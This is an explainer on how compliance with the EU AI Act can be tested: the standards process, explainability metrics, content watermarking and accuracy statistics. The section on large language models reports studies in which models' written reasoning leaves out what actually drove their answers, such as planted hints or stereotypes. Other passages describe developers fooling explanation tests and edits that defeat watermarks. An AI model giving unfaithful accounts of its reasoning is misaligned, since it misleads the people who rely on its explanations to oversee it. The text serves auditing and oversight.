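The floor is the lowest score the provider will accept. The baseline is a reference score, such as the result of an approved version of the system. With a floor of 0.85, a baseline of 0.92 and a tolerated loss of 0.03, the threshold is 0.92 − 0.03 = 0.89, which is above the floor. If the baseline were 0.86, the subtraction would give 0.83, so the threshold would be the floor, 0.85.

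The formula is easy to automate and good for catching sudden deterioration, but much less useful for deciding whether a system was adequate in the first place. A provider with a baseline of 0.97 has to reach 0.94, while a competitor with a baseline of 0.88 has to reach only 0.85, so a score of 0.90 would fail the first provider's system and pass the second's.

A slow decline can also pass the test. If the provider resets the baseline with every release, the next version can pass with 0.89, which lowers the following threshold to 0.86. A version that scores 0.86 then passes too, and after that only the floor of 0.85 limits any further decline. A provider can avoid this by keeping the original baseline, but the formula doesn't require it.

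The choice of floor therefore matters a great deal, and for most Annex III systems only the provider checks it before the product goes on sale. An authority can request the documentation later and dispute the 0.85, but it would need grounds beyond the formula. It would have to show that comparable systems do clearly better or that a score of 0.85 exposes people to an unacceptable risk. A declared threshold is sound only if the comparison or risk analysis behind it is sound, so a standard most needs to specify how that comparison or analysis is done.

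### The fallback

If the standards don't arrive, the Commission could write the technical rules itself. Article 41 lets it adopt common specifications when, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline and the standards are unlikely to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline twice, but it is debatable whether the remaining citations are likely soon enough.

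Common specifications would be somewhat harder to ignore than harmonised standards, because a provider who departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. In February 2026 the European Commission wrote that it was not planning any. One reason may be that they would make the Commission responsible for any number they contained. The Commission said it would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate, and that in the meantime it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Providers could learn from guidance what the Commission expects, but following it creates no presumption of conformity, so they would still have to prove compliance.

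In October 2026, the Commission also proposed changes to the standardisation system as a whole. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that these should make the system faster and give smaller companies more say. The changes will probably come too late for the first standards under the AI Act.

### Who writes the standards

The people who draft the standards decide how much freedom providers keep, and many of them work for companies that will have to comply. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, complained about this to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint was formally about the Commission's supervision. The group argued that a few large companies dominated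 the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

The European Commission answered that writing technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are their main users. It also objected to applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, which would exclude any company that provides AI systems, and with it much of the knowledge JTC 21 needs. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts.

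That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It adds four groups together, and "independents" could include the consultants whose clients the complaint was about. It also counts people rather than how much they take part, and a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting, while a charity may send an expert to only a few. The public can't examine the results because they are on an internal platform that requires a login. The only affiliation the Commission could see there for each expert was the national body that had appointed them, so it could neither confirm nor refute the charge of dominance from its own records.

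In a reply that the Commission attached, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry, which is open to all interested parties, and to steps beyond their usual practice, such as a committee website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. Their rules still keep working documents within the organisations involved. In their statement on the emergency measures, they also said that JTC 21 had attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation.

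Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). All three receive EU funding for their standardisation work, but the Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process. The small drafting group of October 2025 may have made things harder for them, because they could comment on the six delayed drafts only after others had written them.

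The two sides also disagreed about the law. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission reads this as applying only once it has cited a standard. On that reading, the public gained a right to see EN 18286 in October 2026 but has no right to see the drafts or the minutes of the meetings that produced it. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, noted that the Court had not decided whether the ruling also covers documents from the drafting process.

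Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The summary of her decision, European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), says that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of the finished standards was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The announcement two days later, European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), put this request in its headline.

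The Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to act on her suggestions. If the Commission does nothing, outsiders will be able to read each standard once it is cited, but they won't learn who argued for or against including numbers in it.

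## How can transparency and explainability be assessed?

The European standard on transparency is still a draft, so providers have to decide for themselves how to test whether a system is transparent enough. They need more than one score, because different people need different explanations. An authority wants to know how a credit model works in general, while a refused applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down. A 300-page technical file could satisfy the authority without explaining the refusal to the applicant.

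The table gives one possible objective for each audience, using the example of a bank that uses a credit-scoring system. The Act contains none of these objectives, and a provider would still have to add thresholds to them.

| Provision | Audience | Possible objective | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities | The simplified description of the model in the technical file predicts its decisions | Share of unseen applications on which description and model agree |
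| Article 13 | Deployers | Loan officers who have read only the instructions for use interpret scores correctly | Share of correct answers about realistic cases |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Human overseers | Explanations help reviewers spot wrong recommendations | Share of planted errors caught, with and without explanations |
| Article 86 | The person affected | Changing the factor named in a refusal letter would have changed the decision | Share of sampled letters for which this is true |

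Annex IV requires the technical file to describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms. Article 13 covers the instructions for use, which, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and, where applicable, help deployers interpret the output. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links several of these clauses to explanation techniques. But a provider can do much to help deployers interpret the output without such techniques. For example, if the instructions state that one in eight applicants with a score of 45 later defaulted, a loan officer can interpret that score without knowing how the model arrived at it.

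Article 14(4)(c) requires that the people who can overrule the system be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The objective in the table is stricter, because a reviewer who understands an output may still fail to notice that it is wrong. Effective oversight also depends on much more than the explanation.

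Article 86 covers the main elements of the bank's decision as well as the model's part in it. If a loan officer refused the applicant because of a document the model never saw, even a perfect explanation of the model would omit the real reason. According to the text published by the European Commission, the right to an explanation is subject to exceptions in EU or national law and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

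The General Data Protection Regulation already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month. The court held that providing a complex formula is not enough, but that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC calls for something similar under Article 86 of the AI Act, arguing that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

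### Four ways to explain one refusal

A toy credit model can show how the main methods work. Every applicant starts with 80 points. The model deducts 10 for an income below €35,000, 10 for savings below €5,000, another 12 if both are low, and 3 for less than two years in the current job. The bank lends at 65 points or more. Ana earns €30,000, has saved €1,000 and started her job a year ago. She scores 80 − 10 − 10 − 12 − 3 = 45, and the bank refuses her.

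Feature attribution divides the 35 points between Ana and a reference applicant, here someone with no deductions, among the inputs. The awkward part is the 12-point deduction, which belongs to income and savings jointly. Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by switching the inputs from the reference applicant's values to Ana's one at a time, in every possible order. Each input's value is the average change it causes:

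φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S is any set of inputs that doesn't include i. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have Ana's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Switching to Ana's income lowers the score by 10 points if savings still have the reference value and by 22 if savings already have Ana's low value. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so income contributes the average, −16. Savings also contribute −16 and the job contributes −3, so the three contributions add up to −35.

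With n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. SHAP, the most common software for this, therefore often estimates the values from a sample of them. It also usually averages over many real applicants instead of using one reference.

A local surrogate is a simple formula that imitates the model around one case. The best-known method, LIME, generates artificial applicants who resemble Ana, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the scores, counting the applicants most like her more heavily. If the artificial applicants differ from Ana by at most €2,000 in income and savings and a few months in the job, they all score 45, and the formula gives every input a weight of zero. If they differ more widely, income and savings become important. The explanation therefore depends on how much the artificial applicants are allowed to vary, a setting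 that Ana doesn't see.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. With €5,000 in savings, Ana would have scored 67 and got the loan. An income of €35,000 would also have brought her to 67, so the bank has two true explanations and can choose which one to send.

The fourth approach is to use a model that people can read, such as a points table, a short list of rules or a small decision tree. The toy model is one, so Ana could check her score by hand and nobody would need SHAP. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models. They can be less accurate on images or text, but the loss is often small on tables of data like the one in this example. They also have to stay simple enough to read, since a points table with 400 rows would be no easier to follow than a black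 box.

An attribution and a counterfactual can appear to contradict each other. Saving more would raise Ana's score from 45 to 67, partly because it removes the joint deduction. But if she adds only the 16 points attributed to savings, she gets 61 and may conclude that saving more won't help. Both explanations are correct, but only the counterfactual shows her what she could do.

### How the metrics work

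Fidelity is the easiest metric to calculate for a surrogate that describes the whole model. A tester runs the surrogate and the model on the same applications and counts how often they agree. Suppose the model refuses 100 out of 1,000 applications, and the surrogate disagrees with it on 40, all of them refusals. Fidelity is then 96% overall but only 60% for the people who are most likely to ask for an explanation. A provider should therefore report fidelity separately for refused and accepted applications.

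Testers often use deletion and insertion to assess attributions. A deletion test replaces Ana's values with the reference values one at a time, starting with the input that the explanation ranks highest, and records how quickly the gap closes. In the order income, savings, job, the gap falls from 35 to 13, 3 and 0, and the area under this curve is 33.5. In the opposite order, the gap falls from 35 to 32, 10 and 0, and the area is 59.5. A smaller area is better because the explanation should rank the most important inputs first.

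Insertion starts from the reference applicant and adds Ana's values, so a larger area is better. The area is 59.5 for the first order and 33.5 for the second. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give 26 for the first order and −26 for the second.

These figures depend on what replaces the deleted values. If the reference applicant had €4,000 in savings, replacing Ana's €1,000 would change nothing. Her Shapley values would then be −22 for income, −3 for the job and 0 for savings, even though the model and applicant are the same. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to this choice. One precaution is to run the tests with two kinds of replacement, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does.

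*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains two related measures that involve only the top few inputs. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when a tester removes those inputs, and sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only those inputs. For Ana's 35-point gap, with income and savings as the top two inputs, comprehensiveness is 32 and sufficiency is 3, both good results. The paper also describes a check on whether the attributions add up to the difference between the two predictions. Shapley values pass this check by construction, so a provider that uses them can't present passing as evidence of quality.

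All these measures are meant to capture fidelity, also called faithfulness. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A test report that gives a "faithfulness score" without defining it exactly is therefore nearly useless.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The tester can change Ana's savings to €1,050, explain the decision again and check whether the top two reasons are the same. A common numerical measure is the largest ratio found between the change in the explanation and the change in the input. For methods that use random samples, the tester should also repeat the explanation with the same input. But perfect stability isn't always desirable. If Ana's savings rise from €4,990 to €5,000, the explanation should change because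 the model treats her differently.

Sparsity is the number of inputs in an explanation. A letter to Ana that lists only income and savings still covers 32 of the 35 points.

User studies measure whether explanations help the people who receive them. For a lending model, for example, a tester randomly divides loan officers into two groups and gives explanations to only one. Both groups then predict what the model will do with new applicants, or review recommendations that include planted errors. The metric is the difference between the groups in correct predictions or detected errors. The tester should also count the correct recommendations that officers overturn, because a group that rejects everything will catch every error. Questionnaires about trust and satisfaction are cheaper, but officers can be satisfied with explanations that mislead them.

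### Ranking the methods against the Act

While the Act was still a proposal, *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) set out four criteria for a legally useful metric. It should help people assess risks to fundamental rights, work for every kind of model, suit audiences with different goals, and be accessible and reproducible. No family of metrics clearly met all four. Tests with human subjects suit any model and audience but are expensive and hard to reproduce, while automatic measures of cause and effect do not account for what the audience wants to know. The most promising family treated explanations as answers to questions, and two of the survey's authors had proposed the metric that represented it.

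Five years later, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, ranked explanation methods instead of metrics. They chose ten methods that work with any model and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Three concern faithfulness, which covers whether the method identifies only inputs that matter, whether it identifies all of them, and whether it covers the model's full rationale. Two concern robustness (stability and resistance to manipulation), and the last two are sparsity and level of detail. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised every one after consulting the literature.

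A lawyer on the team decided which properties each provision requires. Article 86, for example, calls for sparsity but not for a full rationale, which fits its reference to the "main elements" of a decision. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The score for each group of properties is:

group score = sum of (weight × rating ÷ 5) ÷ sum of weights

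A method's overall score is the average of its scores in the groups that the provision requires. Under Article 86, SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for sparsity, which averages 0.80. Methods that explain only individual decisions get no score for Article 11, which requires a general description, and methods that show only average behaviour get none for Article 86. Sovrano and colleagues list the top three methods for each provision. The remaining figures in the table follow from their ratings and formula.

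| Method | What it produces | Art. 86 | Arts. 13–14 | Art. 11, Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A contribution for each input | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules selected with the help of SHAP | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| PDP | A curve of an input's average effect | – | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| RuleFit | Rules combined with a linear formula | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| ICE | A separate effect curve for each case | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
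| CEM | Features whose presence or absence decides the case | 0.67 | 0.64 | – |
| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 0.67 | 0.61 | – |
| Anchors | A short rule that is enough for the decision | 0.68 | 0.53 | – |
| Decision tree | A tree that imitates the model | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| LIME | A linear formula around one case | 0.40 | 0.30 | – |

SHAP ranks first for every provision. Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence and presenting the results as simpler rules or decision trees. They also warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

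The scores are less reliable than their two decimal places imply. Anchors ranks second for Article 86 despite having the lowest possible rating for stability, a property that the researchers class as mandatory. The formula takes an average, so the method's top rating for sparsity offsets its low rating for stability. If the sparsity rating were 4 instead of 5, Anchors would fall to fifth place. The researchers found that the rankings held when they varied the legal weights, but they did not vary the ratings, which are more subjective.

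SHAP's top rating for faithfulness is also open to dispute. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP's average insertion score on tabular data was worse than that of a random baseline. This result isn't conclusive, because the paper promotes a rival method and its tests replace inputs with random numbers, which can create applicants who could not exist. But it is a reason for a provider to test SHAP on its own model before relying on a general ranking. The ranking also leaves out models that are readable by design, which may be the best choice for a bank that has not built its system yet.

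### Why a good score may not be enough

If a bank told every refused applicant "your income is too low", its explanations would be perfectly stable and very short, but many would be false. Fidelity tests should catch this, but a developer can deliberately fool some of them. SHAP and LIME explain a model's decisions by running it on artificial applicants, who often have odd combinations of features. A developer can train a model to detect these applicants and treat them fairly while it discriminates against real people. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) cites several studies of such manipulation. An authority can make it harder by taking real applications, changing one input to another realistic value and comparing the model's decisions with the explanations.

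An accurate explanation may also mislead people. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who is told that she would get a loan if she had $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that having more than $14,000 would also be fine and that being 34 by then won't matter. With a complicated model, either assumption can be false, and she could not tell from the explanation.

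Their remedy is an "explanation card" that specifies how far the advice holds. On the card for one model, trained on German credit data, the advice is to save 100 Deutschmarks, with warnings that this works only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account and that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the result. Mathematically, a counterfactual is stable if every input has a lower and an upper limit around it and the model approves everyone whose inputs fall within those limits. Ana's limits are wide, because with at least €5,000 saved her score couldn't fall below 67, so she would get the loan at any income and after any time in her job.

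This makes Article 86 easier to test than a general faithfulness score would, because the bank makes a specific claim and an auditor can look for a counterexample. For a complicated model, however, the limits may be so narrow that the advice is useless, in which case the bank shouldn't send it.

SHAP and a counterfactual gave Ana different impressions because they are designed for different questions. Such disagreement is less serious than the provider's freedom to choose among explanations. A provider that tries five methods and three reference applicants can pick the combination in which an embarrassing input disappears, as savings did in the example. Article 9(8) already requires providers to define test metrics in advance, and it would be sensible to fix the explanation method and the reference applicant at the same time.

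High technical scores don't establish that an explanation helps people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But seeing how a model worked made participants worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. An explanation could therefore pass a test for transparency under Article 13 while weakening the human oversight required by Article 14.

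User studies are the obvious way to assess transparency and explainability, but they are too expensive for a bank to repeat with every monthly update. The bank could run automatic tests on each version and repeat the user study when the model, the display or the group of users changes substantially. The studies should use the people who will do the job, since results from online volunteers may not apply to experienced loan officers.

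*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung et al., 2024) notes that the Act sets no threshold for explainability and warns that companies may produce explanations just to tick a box. It points to American credit law, which requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Telling applicants that they did not reach the required score isn't enough. That rule has no numerical threshold either, but an outsider can read a refusal letter and check whether it complies. Guidance on Article 86 could adopt a similar rule without waiting for researchers to agree on a metric.

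### Large language models

Some of these tests also work for large language models. If a CV-sorting tool relies on one, the provider can remove a section of a CV, run the tool again and compare the scores. A CV with six sections has only 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so the provider can even compute exact Shapley values. With 600 words instead of six sections, exact computation is infeasible and the provider would have to use estimates. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so each comparison needs several runs.

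A model can now generate its own explanation. For example, a model that scores job applicants may output that an applicant lacks management experience, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to read, but it is also an output of the model and doesn't necessarily describe what determined the score. If the score rises by eight points when the provider changes only the applicant's name, an explanation that mentions only experience has left out a cause.

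Researchers have used this kind of test for several years. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed two models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In another test, the models gave answers in line with social stereotypes and cited other reasons.

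Models trained to reason at length did better, though not by enough. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of them and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these percentages are weak evidence about tools on sale today. A provider can still usefully repeat the test with its own model and the factors that matter for its use, such as names, ages or gaps in employment.

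This test can detect only the influences that the tester thinks to check, so a good result doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful in general. Some model developers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so a company building a CV tool may be unable to examine the original text.

Another approach is to compare the explanations that different groups receive. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) measures whether a model's explanations are shorter, more negative or less specific for some groups, which an auditor can do without access to the model. This helps detect unequal treatment, but explanations can be similar across groups and still be false. There is no accepted metric for whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. Until there is one, a bank or employer that passes on such text under Article 86 should first check the stated reasons by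 changing the inputs.

### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 covers a simpler kind of transparency, whether people know that AI is involved. Providers must disclose that a chatbot is AI, unless this is obvious, and mark AI-generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and unreviewed AI-written texts on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

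Marking is easier to measure than explainability because a tester knows which files carry a mark. The detection rate is the share of marked files that the detector finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unmarked files that it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a detector. If 100 out of 10,000 images carry a mark, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate will flag 99 marked images and 99 unmarked ones.

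The detection rate also has to stay high after editing. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) tested eight invisible image watermarks at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. After ordinary edits with AI tools, such as swapping an object or changing the style, seven of them still averaged detection rates of at least 98.6%. The eighth, Tree-Ring, had rates between 63% and 80%, depending on the editing tool. Further processing, such as compression or blurring, reduced Tree-Ring's rate to between 36% and 47%, while four of the others stayed above 99%.

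Text is harder to watermark. A typical text watermark uses a secret key and the few preceding tokens (words or parts of words) to slightly shift the choice of each token. If the choice depends on four preceding tokens, replacing one token at random can remove the evidence from that token and the next four. Replacing 10% of the tokens this way leaves, on average, 59% (0.9⁵) of the signal. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, simulated a simple watermark of this kind. With 10% of tokens replaced, their detector confirmed the mark in 24% of texts with 200 tokens and 90% of texts with 3,200. It reported most of the short texts as inconclusive, which is better than misclassifying them.

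In one test, a detector calibrated on unedited text missed at least 80% of marked texts after 15% of their tokens were replaced, compared with about 10% before. A detection rate measured only on unedited output is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector works on texts found online, which may have been edited.

The current *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) takes account of much of this. Providers that sign it generally mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. For plain text, which can't carry metadata, a watermark is enough, and very short texts are exempt. Signatories must measure error rates on content of different lengths and types, and repeat the measurements after compression, cropping, paraphrasing and deliberate attacks. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end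 of July. The Commission considers the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but signing it doesn't create a presumption of conformity, as Delbianco and colleagues point out.

The code calls for "low error rates" but sets no threshold. It expressly uses no quantitative metric for effectiveness and relies on whether people can access and understand the results. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) had instead interpreted effectiveness to include the quality of the model's output. The code also requires a watermark on plain text longer than 200 tokens, although at that length the simulated detector couldn't confirm most of the marks after light editing. The code lets providers restrict such detectors to verified experts, so a teacher or employer checking a short text may not have access.

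## How can accuracy and reliability be assessed?

Accuracy is easier to test than explainability because a tester can usually compare a system's answers with the correct ones. Article 15 requires the provider to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life and to declare that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. Recital 74, quoted in the accuracy guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025), urges providers to keep this information "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". Even a true declaration of 95% accuracy can mislead a hospital.

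### What the law means by accuracy

Engineers usually define accuracy as the share of answers that are correct. The Act doesn't define it, and in early 2022 ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, complained that the draft relied on a metric that is often misleading. In its later request for standards, the Commission defined accuracy more widely, as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed" (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*). Under that definition, the share of correct answers is only one possible metric. The request is addressed to the standards bodies and doesn't bind providers, but it is good evidence of how the Commission reads Article 15.

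The difference between definitions of accuracy matters most when a system looks for something rare. Davenport's *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* compares two tests for a cancer that affects 1% of people. One always reports "no cancer" and is wrong in 1% of cases. The other detects every cancer but raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy people, so it is wrong in 1.98% of cases. If accuracy means the share of correct results, as engineers define it, the first test is more accurate even though it never detects cancer.

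### Choosing a metric for a rare condition

Real models usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a hospital tries two screening models on the same 1,000 people, 40 of whom have the disease. The first four rows of the table form each model's confusion matrix, which counts its right and wrong answers by type.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 10 | 36 |
| Ill people missed | 30 | 4 |
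| Healthy people flagged | 20 | 96 |
| Healthy people cleared | 940 | 864 |
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are correct | 95% | 90% |
| Sensitivity (recall): share of ill people flagged | 25% | 90% |
| Specificity: share of healthy people cleared | 98% | 90% |
| Precision: share of flagged people who are ill | 33% | 27% |

Model A has 95% accuracy but misses three out of four ill people. A doctor who cleared everyone without looking would score 96%.

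Which model is better depends on how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is U times as bad, the total harm is 30U + 20 for model A and 4U + 96 for model B, so B is better once U exceeds about 2.9. Choosing a model by accuracy means setting U to 1. For a serious disease that doctors can cure if they find it early, U should be much higher than 3, so the hospital should choose B.

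AESIA uses a different metric, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), in its example of a system that sorts complaints into true and false. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is useful for comparing models before choosing a cut-off. But it doesn't measure how many true complaints the system will treat as false at the cut-off in use, which is the risk the provider in the example wants to control, so the example sensibly adds the confusion matrix.

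### Who should decide which errors matter?

In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) divide an evaluation into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. They argue that each involves a value judgement. The paper is a legal and technical analysis without new experiments, and its running example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It begins with an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. A system that never found a melanoma could be about as accurate in the general population.

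The researchers discuss a penalty factor like U, but note that some people reject weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. Combining several metrics into one score still requires such a judgement. The F-score, for instance, combines precision and recall, with a parameter for their relative importance. Its formula is non-linear, so an auditor can't easily work out how much weight each received. Separate metrics are more transparent, but the provider still has to make that judgement when setting a threshold for each.

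Two hospitals could reasonably set different performance thresholds for the same melanoma model. If the model replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should outperform dermatologists. If it only supplements ordinary visits to a general practitioner, lower performance may be enough.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds can't work across all the high-risk uses in the Act. They expect the standards to leave the main choices to providers, with authorities making the final decision. Providers should make these choices deliberately, consult several disciplines and document the value judgements as well as the numbers. Auditors and authorities need enough expertise to challenge the providers' choices.

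This is convincing for the Act as a whole but less so for a specific use, since EU rules for some laboratory tests, including HIV tests, already set minimum values for sensitivity and specificity. The paper also doesn't propose a way to settle disagreements, for example between a dermatologist who wants a higher U and a hospital manager who has to pay for the extra appointments. The provider will often choose U before either of them sees the product.

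Deployers can at least judge a test result if the provider describes it in terms they understand. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist for recruitment software, with questions for providers about their accuracy threshold and whether deployers can understand the documentation. A recruiter will learn more from "the tool rejects one in ten applicants you would have interviewed" than from "a recall of 0.90".

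### How much can a test result support?

A test covers only a sample of the cases that a system will meet. If a model answers 940 out of 1,000 test cases correctly, its accuracy p in the sample is 94%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n] = 0.94 ± 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000) = 0.94 ± 0.015

The result therefore supports a true accuracy of roughly 92.5% to 95.5%. If testers repeated the procedure many times with new random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The Wilson interval, a formula that works better for small samples and extreme percentages, gives 92.4% to 95.3%. A provider with a threshold of 94% hasn't shown that the model meets it, because the lower end of the interval is below 94%. The provider would need 4,000 cases to halve the width of the interval.

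For a rare condition, the number of ill people tested matters more than the total. Model B's sensitivity of 90% was measured on 40 ill patients, giving a Wilson interval of 77% to 96%. A margin of three percentage points would require about 384 ill patients, which means screening about 9,600 people. Claims of very low failure rates need far more data.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. A thousand photographs of 250 patients contain less information than photographs of a thousand patients, because a model that misreads one photograph of a mole will probably misread another of the same mole. With four photographs per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between errors on the same patient, the test provides about as much information as 400 independent cases, and the interval widens to between 91.7% and 96.3%. Bootstrapping, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe as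 the most common approach in machine learning, estimates the uncertainty by drawing many new test sets from the existing one. Here the tester should draw patients rather than individual photographs.

### When the test set is misleading

An average can hide a group for which the model works badly. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test cases are people over 70, and the model is right for 42 of them. Its accuracy for this group is 84%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 92%, while its overall accuracy is 94%. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include accuracy for specific persons or groups, but the Act doesn't specify how many test cases each group needs. A provider that checks 20 groups should expect about one of the 95% intervals to miss the true value by chance.

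Combinations of characteristics are even harder to represent in test data. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the shares of chosen groups the same in the training and test data. But a test set with the right shares of women and Black patients can still contain very few Black women.

AESIA's complaints example collects equal numbers of complaints from every territory in Spain. This helps to estimate accuracy in small territories but can distort the estimate of overall accuracy. If a system is 96% accurate in a territory that produces 90% of complaints and 80% accurate in another that produces the rest, its overall accuracy is 94.4%. A sample split equally between the two would give 88%. To correct this, the provider needs to weight the results by each territory's actual share of complaints.

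Wrong labels add an error that the confidence interval doesn't include. If 20 of the 1,000 labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong, a model scored as getting 940 answers right could have got anywhere from 920 to 960 right. The lower figure applies if the model repeats all the labellers' mistakes, which is plausible when it was trained on labels from the same people. For a CV-sorting tool, the label is often a past recruiter's decision, so high accuracy may only show that the tool imitates that recruiter.

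Leakage means that information from the test data has reached the model during development. If 200 of the 1,000 test cases were also in the training data and the model got all of them right, it answered 740 of the other 800 correctly, so its accuracy on new cases was 92.5% rather than 94%. AESIA's example keeps the sets separate by giving each complaint an identifier calculated from its text. This catches exact copies, but a copy with one extra comma would get a different identifier. Pictures of the same patient in both sets cause a similar problem, so the provider should split the data by patient.

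Choosing a model by its test score is a subtler form of leakage. An experiment that Frohnapfel and colleagues ran for another purpose shows the effect. They generated artificial data in which half of the cases were easy and the other half had random labels, so no model could expect more than about 75% accuracy on new cases. The best of 10,000 models still scored 78.2% on the test set, presumably by luck. Developers should compare models on separate validation data and use the test set only at the end.

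### What ISO/IEC 4213 standardises

The international specification ISO/IEC TS 4213 (ISO/IEC, 2022) already covers much of this assessment for classification models. It explains how to prepare data, limit leakage, establish correct labels, choose baselines for comparison and report results. It also defines the common metrics and warns that accuracy alone can be inappropriate when one class is much larger than another.

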